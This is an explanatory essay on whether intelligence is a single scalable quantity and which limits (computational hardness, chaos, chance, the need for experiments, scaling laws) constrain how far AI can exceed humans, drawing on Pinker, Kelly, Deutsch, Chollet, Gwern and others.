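Pinker thinks intelligence has no unit because it isn't a single quantity. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this correlation with a statistical factor called g. The writer Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker defends g, and asked why it wouldn't make sense to extrapolate it well beyond the highest human score. In a reply that Aaronson published in July 2022, Pinker said that g measures differences among humans, within the narrow range they occupy. He compared it to the overall rating that a consumer magazine gives a car. The rating is informative because a car with a better engine often has a better sound system too. But it doesn't explain how engines work, and no engineer could build a "supervehicle" by imagining a higher rating.

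Pinker adds that if superintelligence meant an enormous IQ score, it would have existed since the 1970s. A few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person, and early AI programs beat people at other parts of IQ tests, such as analogies. None of this helped anyone build a self-driving car or cure cancer.

Steven Pinker calls intelligence "a gadget" in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He thinks it consists of particular mechanisms, such as search and pattern-matching, each of which solves certain problems in certain environments. He therefore compares "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can imagine Superman's flight, strength and X-ray vision, but no single physiology produces all three, and nobody will get them by taking more steroids. Machines can fly and take X-ray images, but they use a different technology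 for each.

The superpower comparison is a good argument against the idea that one quantity raises every ability at once. But it gives no reason to doubt that machines can far exceed humans at particular tasks, as cranes do in strength, and it does not show that no machine could combine many such abilities. Aaronson replies by imagining a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why one invention would do such different things, but the general-purpose computer does them all.

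Pinker answers that imagination misleads in both directions. People in the 1960s predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which never arrived because they would be very hard to build and of doubtful benefit. He could also have said that a computer needs a separate program for each of the sceptic's tasks, so general hardware doesn't imply general ability. Language models are a better counterexample, because one training process gives them many abilities. According to Astral Codex Ten, many researchers once expected progress to come from hand-built knowledge of linguistics or vision, but OpenAI did better by training one big network on a lot of text. This weakens Pinker's claim that each success needs its own engineering, although it doesn't show that every ability improves at the same rate.

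### Kelly's five counter-claims

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a broader case in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website, The Technium. He identified five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and answered each with a claim he thought had more evidence.

| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
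| We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain any copy of human thinking in another medium |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| Exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

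Kelly supports the first counter-claim with examples from animals. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, and nobody has a scale that ranks a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. But calling "smarter than humans" meaningless goes too far. Kelly expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions, and a machine that exceeded us in all of them would be smarter than us however we combined them.

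Kelly doubts that one machine could be best at everything, because engineers face trade-offs and a general-purpose mind cannot match specialised ones at their own jobs. He may be right, but a general system could beat people without matching specialised machines, and it could also hand each job to a specialised program. Kelly notes that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class outdo any individual at running, lifting and cutting, though no single machine beats an average person at everything. Even so, industry completely changed physical work.

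Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, defended a version of the second counter-claim in 2025. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, he called human generality an illusion that arises because we can only think of problems we can grasp. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied by distinguishing general from universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports. The distinction matters because a mind can handle a wide range of problems without handling all of them.

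Kelly's third counter-claim applies only to machines that copy human thinking, which a machine may not need to do, just as a crane doesn't copy muscle. His fifth resembles Pinker's point that science has to wait for experiments. Only the fourth addresses unlimited capability. Kelly argues that science knows of no other physical dimension that is infinite, so reason is probably finite too. This analogy doesn't prove that intelligence is finite, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks intelligence is an exception. He then asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, but he grants that calculators and search engines have passed us, which rules this out for some dimensions. He ends by conceding that someone may yet find a universal measure of intelligence or discover that intelligence is infinite.

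### Strength is also a bundle of abilities

Alexander accepts that intelligence isn't a single thing but denies that this matters much. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many claims about boxing, wrestling, weights and grip. The shorthand works because these abilities go together. Grip strength in one hand has a correlation of 0.76 with grip strength in the other, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, is 0.72. He argues that if "strength" is a usable concept, "intelligence" is too.

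Treating strength or intelligence as one quantity is a shorthand that fails in close cases. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at weightlifting, and then there is no answer to who is stronger. Alexander thinks there is likewise no answer to whether Einstein or Beethoven was more intelligent, though Einstein was clearly more intelligent than a toddler.

Alexander's correlations, however, come from people, who share a body plan. Good health and testosterone strengthen every muscle, so arm and leg strength rise together. A crane can lift thousands of tonnes but can't box, so we can't infer from correlations among humans which abilities will go together in machines. His evidence about machines is that GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. He expects larger networks to become smarter than humans in many ways, though perhaps not in every way.

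The satire by Garfinkel and colleagues refutes the common objection that "human-level intelligence" is meaningless by giving a mock proof that "human-level largeness" is meaningless. A large crane is bigger than a person in height, volume and weight, so a machine can exceed humans even without an agreed way to combine these measures. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* argues that a machine can also exceed humans without a precise threshold, just as a child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee though nobody can name the day it happens.

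Other objections survive because size is easy to measure. Metres and kilograms show exactly how much larger one thing is than another, which most test scores can't do. The square-cube law also links the measures of size, but no known law links skill at algebra to skill at negotiation. A footnote in the satire says that lamp posts already exceed humans "in narrow dimensions", and critics of AI suspect that the same is true of today's systems. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped to develop the argument in AGI Friday, still expects even very skilled AIs to do some things that look incredibly stupid to us and are bad for the AIs themselves. He doesn't think this makes them safe.

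### When "more capable" has a definite meaning

Suppose three systems take five tests, each marked out of 100. The scores are invented.

| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 60 | 92 |
| Programming | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Science questions | 85 | 65 | 88 |
| Visual puzzles | 30 | 75 | 78 |
| Managing a long project | 40 | 70 | 72 |
| Plain average | 65 | 68 | 83 |

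System C beats A and B on every task, so it has the highest average under any choice of weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive. It would still lead on every task if the examiners re-marked a test on a different scale that kept the results in the same order. The claim that C is more capable than A on these five tasks therefore has a definite meaning, even without a single quantity called intelligence.

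B leads A on the plain average, by 68 to 65. If mathematics counts double, A leads by about 69 to 67. Suppose the first three tasks share a weight w equally and the last two share the rest equally. A's average is then 35 + 50w and B's is 72.5 − 7.5w, so A leads once w exceeds about 65 per cent. Neither weighting is the correct one. An employer would have good reason to choose A as a programmer and B as a project manager.

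Crane buyers face the same choice, since a crane that lifts more than its rival at 50 metres may lift less at 100.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, argues that the case of A and B is the normal one. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are so many of both, and no neutral way to list or weight them, any formula for a single score has an equally plausible alternative that gives a very different score. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks, subhuman at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. An excellent IQ score therefore doesn't prove that a system has broad ability, and one absurd mistake doesn't prove that it lacks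 general intelligence, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack it.

This is a strong case against a single scale, but it doesn't limit how far a machine can go along any one dimension. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. That doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale. A different architecture explains why a machine's strengths are distributed differently from ours, but even the machine's weakest ability could be above the human level.

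### Do AI test scores rise together?

The more closely abilities are correlated, the more often one system will beat another at every task. If two systems were evenly matched on each task and their results were independent, the first would win all of five tasks one time in 32, and all of 20 tasks about one time in a million. If all the tasks measured one ability, the better system would win all of them.

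AI benchmarks are much nearer to the second case. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, close to Alexander's figure for the SAT. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

Researchers also look for a single weighted combination of scores, or a single underlying factor, that accounts for most of the differences between models. In people, such a factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The figure for AI models is often higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent for 156 language models on 10 benchmarks, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79 per cent for 96 model configurations on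 12 benchmarks. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found only about half.

Such a factor is weaker evidence of a general ability than it looks. Pinker points out that anyone can extract one from any set of correlated scores. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models are better at almost everything, whatever the reason. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the fall. Krakauer found that the main factor's share dropped from 92 per cent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after developers introduced models trained to reason at length, but the second figure is tentative because it rests on four models.

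Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict results on a benchmark left out of the calculation. For four benchmarks meant to represent paid work, a model's average on the other tests predicted 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors predicted 81 per cent. The three factors did better with the statistical methods that fitted best, but worse with others. One number accounts for most of the differences between current models, and the remaining differences are small but probably real.

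Epoch AI found a pattern in that remainder. The second-largest component separated models that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end. The pattern is relevant to why scores rise together. Epoch AI's "deep" explanation is that a single ability underlies them all, so raising it improves everything. Its "contingent" explanation is that developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product, which Epoch AI counts as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

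If the deep explanation is right, adding resources is like strengthening one crane that does every job. If the contingent one is right, it is more like adding different machines to a fleet. The fleet can still exceed people at every task, but each improvement needs its own resources.

Even if AI models share a strong common factor, humans may not fit on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore replaced one scale with four. As of August 2026, it placed the best models above even committees of experts on scientific knowledge, roughly level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and below human experts on abstract puzzles. The estimates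 are rough, because scores existed for only 6 per cent of possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and four of the analysis's ten runs placed the human groups differently. But they fit the case of A and B much better than the case of C.

### If humans can already understand anything

Like Pinker, the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, doubts that machines can be fundamentally smarter than people. But his reason is that human minds are already fully general, whereas Pinker's is that no mind is. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain.

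In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run every possible program if it has enough time and memory. So the only hardware limits on human thought are speed and memory, and people can extend both with the same technology that makes a machine fast. He rejects the suggestion that aliens or AIs might have special hardware for concepts we can never grasp, because any such hardware could only be another computer, and an artificial device could do the same calculations for us.

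Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, at which people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. It seems unlikely that they could all invent quantum computing. Deutsch replied that their brains are adequate but they lack the right knowledge and motives, and that they could learn if their culture and wishes changed. This is hard to test, because he can attribute almost any failure to something the person has not yet learned. A more basic objection, from a commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, is that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has, and that a theory too big to hold in mind is in practice one we can't understand.

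Even if Deutsch is right, and machines could not have ideas that are forever closed to us as ours are to ants, they could still be far faster and have far more memory, like the sped-up Einstein. Someone who read one line a second for 80 years without sleeping would get through about 2.5 billion lines, or a quarter of one per cent of an explanation a trillion lines long. A machine that read a billion lines a second would finish it in 17 minutes. Deutsch would call this a difference of speed alone, but it would still prevent a person from finishing the explanation.

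Deutsch suggests that people could catch up by attaching the machine to their own minds. That changes the baseline from a bare-handed human to a human with a crane. The move resembles the satire's proof that people can be any size because they can put on a thick sweater. Deutsch's version is more serious, since computers really do extend what people can work out. But it still means that unaided people fall behind, and attaching the machine doesn't give either the person or the machine unlimited speed or memory.

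## Which problems set limits that more thinking cannot pass?

Some limits come from the problem itself, so they apply equally to a person, a machine, or the two working together. For some tasks, mathematicians can prove that every possible method needs a minimum number of steps. In a chaotic system, a tiny measurement error can make a forecast useless. Some outcomes depend partly on chance, and some questions depend on facts that nobody has collected yet. Physics also limits how many steps a computer can take, but the first four limits would remain even on a far faster computer.

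### A proved minimum for multiplying matrices

Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent can't be lower than 2 because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2.

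They were wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released a proof that no method can do better. For tables with 10,000 rows, leaving out the constant factors that differ between methods, the exponents mean this:

| Exponent | Multiplications for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 3 (schoolbook) | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 (Strassen, 1969) | 170 billion |
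| 2.371 (2024) | 3 billion |
| 2.25 (the proved minimum) | 1 billion |
| 2 (the old hope) | 100 million |

The November proof also shows that every size n needs at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million at n = 10,000. At that size, no method, however clever, can cut the schoolbook method's multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose some method beat 9/4. Mathematicians could then use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different, and whose parts each take at most three bits as input. A separate proof sets a minimum size for such networks. Enough repetitions would shrink a network below that minimum, which is impossible, so the method can't exist. The argument doesn't depend on who invents the method, so it applies to any intelligence.

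Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had earlier shown that the kind of argument behind the October method could never give an exponent below 9/4, but this left open whether another technique could do better. The November proof covers every technique that treats the entries as numbers and combines them by arithmetic. People can still avoid the limit by changing the task. For example, if most of the entries are zero, a program can skip them.

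The proof limits how much a better method can save, but more hardware can still speed up the calculation. A computer 1,000 times as fast multiplies the same two matrices in a thousandth of the time.

In the same month, Anthropic proved a stricter limit, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The determinant of a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc. The permanent is the same formula without the minus sign, ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but a standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand multiplications. Anthropic's proof rules out a comparable shortcut for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows.

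Decades of failure to beat a method are much weaker evidence of a limit than a proof is. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and since the 1960s the best method for N data points had taken about N log N steps. OpenAI beat that slightly in October 2026. In November it found that the true minimum grows roughly as N times the square root of log N, which Aaronson (2026) celebrated in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. For about a million data points, log N is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the best known method had stayed well above the real limit for 60 years.

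### Hard in the worst case, easy on most days

For many practical problems, the limits rest on an unproved assumption. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but finding one seems to require trying an enormous number of groups. Even a network of 1,000 users has more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300.

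Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions a fast method can check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding large groups of friends is NP-hard, and so are thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and design. If P and NP are different, no NP-hard problem has a fast method that works in every case.

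As of December 2026, nobody has proved that they are different. Fortnow is sure that they are but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Aaronson also expects the limit to be real, but wrote in November that he now feels a proof "is not far".

An approximate answer is often good enough, but some problems are hard even to approximate. The Unique Games conjecture concerns lists of constraints that each link two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises it as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation would do. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in October 2026. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that the proof implies it is NP-hard to approximate a range of optimisation problems even slightly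 better than a standard technique already does.

One such problem is to split a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible link the two groups. Assigning people at random gives, on average, at least half the maximum number of such friendships. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.86 per cent of the maximum. The Unique Games proof implies that guaranteeing 88 per cent is NP-hard, so if P and NP are different, no fast method can guarantee that much.

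Complexity theorists usually judge a method by its worst case, the hardest input of each size, but most inputs that people care about are much easier. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, gives examples from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. The problem is NP-hard, but researchers have found the exact shortest tour for a case with 85,900 cities, and a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.

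Real problems are often easier because they have structure. For example, a puzzle may have many true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "A or B or C must be true". If a program has already set A and B to false, C has to be true, and that may settle several other variables in turn. When the program reaches a contradiction, it records the combination that caused it and never tries it again. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a puzzle of this kind with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. The number of possible combinations has about six million digits, and the program checked almost none of them.

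Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) treats a proof that a problem is NP-hard as a reason to try other approaches, not to give up. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow wrote that, apart from codebreaking, he was running out of real-world problems for which anyone still needs P = NP.

The gap between theory and practice also means that disproving an assumed limit may bring no practical benefit. Until October 2026 many researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the worst-case time needed for 3-SAT, a puzzle like the one above with three variables in each condition, grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it that month with algorithms whose running time grows more slowly, including the one in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). But Szeider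 calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

### Chaos makes each extra day of forecast expensive

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles each day, that it starts at e, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts

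T = log₂(E/e) days.

If a forecast's error doubles every day, starts at 1 unit and makes the forecast useless at 128 units, the forecast lasts seven days, because 2⁷ is 128. Each halving of the starting error adds one day. Measurements a thousand times as accurate therefore add only about ten days, and measurements a million times as accurate add about twenty.

This simple model has steep diminishing returns but no ceiling, since another halving always adds another day. The real atmosphere probably does have a ceiling. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual gusts, grow faster than errors in large ones. As measurements become finer, each halving therefore adds less time than the one before. If the first halving adds one day, the next half a day, the next a quarter and so on, the total never reaches two days. More thinking about the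 same measurements cannot raise that limit.

Forecasts can also be wrong because the forecaster's model of the weather is wrong, and better thinking can fix that. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the three-day forecasts of Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. If errors doubled daily, gaining that day would be like halving the starting error. DeepMind gained it with a better method, so earlier forecasters can't have reached the limit. The result doesn't show how many more days can be gained.

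A good enough controller may not need a long forecast. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will be leaning a minute from now, but a person can keep it upright by correcting each small tilt before it grows. Gwern quotes a remark usually attributed to von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Such control works only where someone can act on the system quickly and often, which nobody can yet do with a hurricane.

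### Chance, and the tie between people and bots

Even a perfect forecaster will often be wrong about an event that is partly random. The error that remains for any predictor, because the outcome is partly random or the needed information is missing, is called irreducible error. (AI models that predict text have a similar floor.)

The Brier score shows how this works. A forecaster gives an event a probability q, and the score is the square of the difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true chance is p, the expected score is

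p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible part, which is 0.21 for an event with a true chance of 70 per cent. A forecaster who says 60 per cent adds 0.01, for an expected score of 0.22. A superintelligence could remove the 0.01 but none of the 0.21. It could do better only by finding information that changed the odds, such as an unpublished poll.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many important tasks are like this. In a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, they argue that human performance is already close to the irreducible error in many areas, and that AI can "blow past" people in relatively few. They also make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

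In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson counts as a statistical tie (*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

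The Cup result counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, though first place in one contest partly reflects luck, and their prediction is strongest for teams. The tie is harder to interpret. The bots closed a large gap and then stayed roughly level with the professionals for two rounds, as we would expect if both teams had reached the floor. But a system about to overtake people would also have to draw level first, and two rounds are too few to show whether the bots have stopped gaining on the professionals or are about to pass them. Not all the questions were geopolitical, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't define "meaningfully".

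A better test would be to average the two teams' forecasts. If either team were using all the available information in the best way, mixing in the other's forecasts couldn't improve its expected score. If the average reliably beat both teams, then neither team's forecasts were as good as the available information allowed, and a better forecaster could outperform them.

### Facts that only an experiment can supply

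Two theories can fit every known fact equally well. Someone who thinks harder may find one of them simpler or more plausible, but the evidence won't favour either until somebody makes an observation for which they predict different results. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, describes human knowledge as a sparse set of facts and reasoning as what fills the gaps between them. In mathematics and programming, the gaps are regular and checking is easy, so better reasoning helps a great deal. He writes that "the limit is contact with reality" in other fields.

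In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how many experiments intelligence can save. Suppose that one of 1,000 chemical compounds causes a reaction, and each experiment can test any mixture of them and shows whether the reaction occurs. A researcher who tests the compounds one at a time may need 999 experiments. A cleverer researcher tests a mixture of half the compounds, keeps the half that must contain the one causing the reaction, and repeats this until only one is left, which takes at most ten experiments. No researcher can guarantee an answer after nine, because nine yes-or-no results can form only 512 different patterns, too few to distinguish 1,000 compounds.

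In this case intelligence cuts the work by a factor of 100 but cannot reduce it further, and an ordinary chemist can achieve the same reduction. In messier research the best next experiment is far harder to find, so a superhuman planner might save much more work, but it would still have to wait for the results.

### Chollet's ball and Smith's reply

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, suggested in March 2026 that intelligence has an upper bound. In posts that Noahpinion reproduces, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, it measures how efficiently a mind turns what it has, such as information, into something useful. He rejects the idea that intelligence is an unbounded quantity like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. Improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making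 a tower taller, because once a ball is nearly round there is little left to improve. Chollet thinks smart people are close to the optimum, though not quite at it.

If intelligence is a ratio of this kind, it can't grow for ever. But a limit on efficiency doesn't limit output. An electric motor that turns 90 per cent of its energy into work can become at most about 11 per cent more efficient, but a crane builder can still fit a motor ten times the size. Chollet accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, though he replies that people can mostly get these from external tools.

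That reply has already failed for some tasks. Gwern notes that by 2018, a person using a machine as a tool no longer played chess or Go better than the machine alone.

Chollet's claim that people are close to the optimum also needs a measure of how close they are, and his posts don't give one. Davidson and colleagues hold a very different view, that machines could learn at least 10,000 times as efficiently as people, but it doesn't rest on a measurement either.

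Smith partly agrees with Chollet. A year earlier, he suggested that people may be near the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as drawing conclusions from sparse data. Smith wrote that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. AI may become better than Tao at mathematics without ever becoming much better than him at choosing a restaurant.

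Even so, Smith expects large gains, because machines combine something like human intelligence with the abilities of computers. One gain is that anyone with the money can build more data centres and run more AI agents at once, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Like the combined lift of a fleet of small cranes, the agents' total capability can grow after each one has stopped improving.

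An AI could also benefit from memory and attention to detail. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody knows how Zeiss does it, not even its employees, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among them. An AI that watched every worker and sensor in a factory could gather such tricks and suggest many small experiments. It would still need the experiments, but it could start the next round much sooner.

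Smith's most ambitious suggestion is that machines can use some regularities that are too complex for a person to grasp or explain, which he calls "cloud laws". His main example is language, which AI models now write fluently although nobody can state the rules behind it. If other subjects are like this, groups of people with good tools won't keep up with machines, because people can share patterns only through conversation.

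Such patterns exist in language. Smith suggests only that they may exist in economics, plasma and turbulent air, and he recognises that some of these may turn out to be chaotic, in which case a larger memory would help very little. A cloud law leaves room for a machine to outperform people, but chaos and chance still limit what the machine can do.

### Does complexity keep AI harmless?

Some critics argue that hard problems will keep AI close to the human level. In Gwern's summary, they reason that most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The best AI would solve slightly larger cases than people do and earn slightly larger rewards. Since slightly larger rewards have small long-term effects, they conclude that AI as a whole will have small effects.

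The chain breaks if any link fails, and Gwern thinks that every link is doubtful. The first ignores approximate answers and the easiness of typical cases. The claim about "slightly larger" cases depends heavily on the kind of problem. Here is the largest case that a computer can finish in a million steps and in a billion, again without constant factors:

| Steps needed for size n | With a million steps | With a billion steps |
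|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| n^(9/4) | 464 | 10,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 19 | 29 |

Only the last row fits the critics' description. Even with a proved minimum on matrix multiplication, a thousand times as much computing lets us multiply matrices with more than 20 times as many rows.

Small advantages can also have large effects. An investor who beats the market by one percentage point a year can make a fortune. Gwern compares the chess ratings of Magnus Carlsen at his peak and the best program of 2016. If we ignore draws, the program should win about 94 per cent of single games but about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches, because Carlsen would have to win three games. Similarly, a forecasting machine near the floor could beat people by only a small margin on each question and still profit over thousands of questions.

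None of this requires unlimited capability. Gwern thinks physical limits make an infinite intelligence unlikely and concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". *Complexity no Bar to AI* also quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than ours.

On the opposite side, Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that talk of superintelligence rests on intuition, whereas hardness has an exact meaning and applies to every solver, "no matter how smart". Hard problems surround people and will surround AIs in the same way. Engineers could also deliberately build barriers out of them, as cryptographers do when they design a code that an attacker can read only by solving a hard problem.

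Pebblebed is right that no amount of intelligence gets past a proved limit. But when an AI happens to meet problems that are hard in the worst case, it mostly faces typical cases, which are often easy, and it doesn't have to find perfect answers. Deliberate barriers are more promising because the designer can choose a case without useful structure, but they are still not proved limits. The codes in common use depend on problems that nobody has yet found a fast way to solve, and Aaronson expects some of the new AI-generated algorithms to break codes now in use.

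An unbreakable code does not stop an attacker who can get around it. Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency has often read protected messages by intercepting computers in the post, exploiting bugs or stealing the keys, none of which requires solving the hard mathematical problem behind the code.

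## What has happened as AI systems received more computing power?

Developers give AI systems more compute in three ways. They train larger models on more text, let trained models practise on tasks with checkable answers, and let finished systems work longer on each question. Training on text has the longest record and the best-tested formulas, which are AI's closest equivalent to a crane's load chart.

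### The price of a better prediction

During pretraining, a language model learns from text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers measure its errors with the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average error over many tokens. A probability of 25 per cent gives a loss of 1.39, 50 per cent gives 0.69, and 100 per cent gives 0, so lower is better.

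A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to compute, data and model size. The best-known early one comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss L fell with compute C as

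L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. The exponent is tiny. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, a cut of about 3.4 per cent, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11 per cent. Halving it takes 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the compute. But the formula held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the loss showed no sign of levelling off at the top of the range.

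Kaplan and colleagues knew that it would have to level off somewhere. After "My favourite food is", even a perfect reader can't be sure of the next word, so some of the error is irreducible. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put this into the formula. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E, the loss of an ideal predictor, stays.

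Work by Hoffmann and colleagues also changed how developers use compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised anyone with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the equal-proportion finding.

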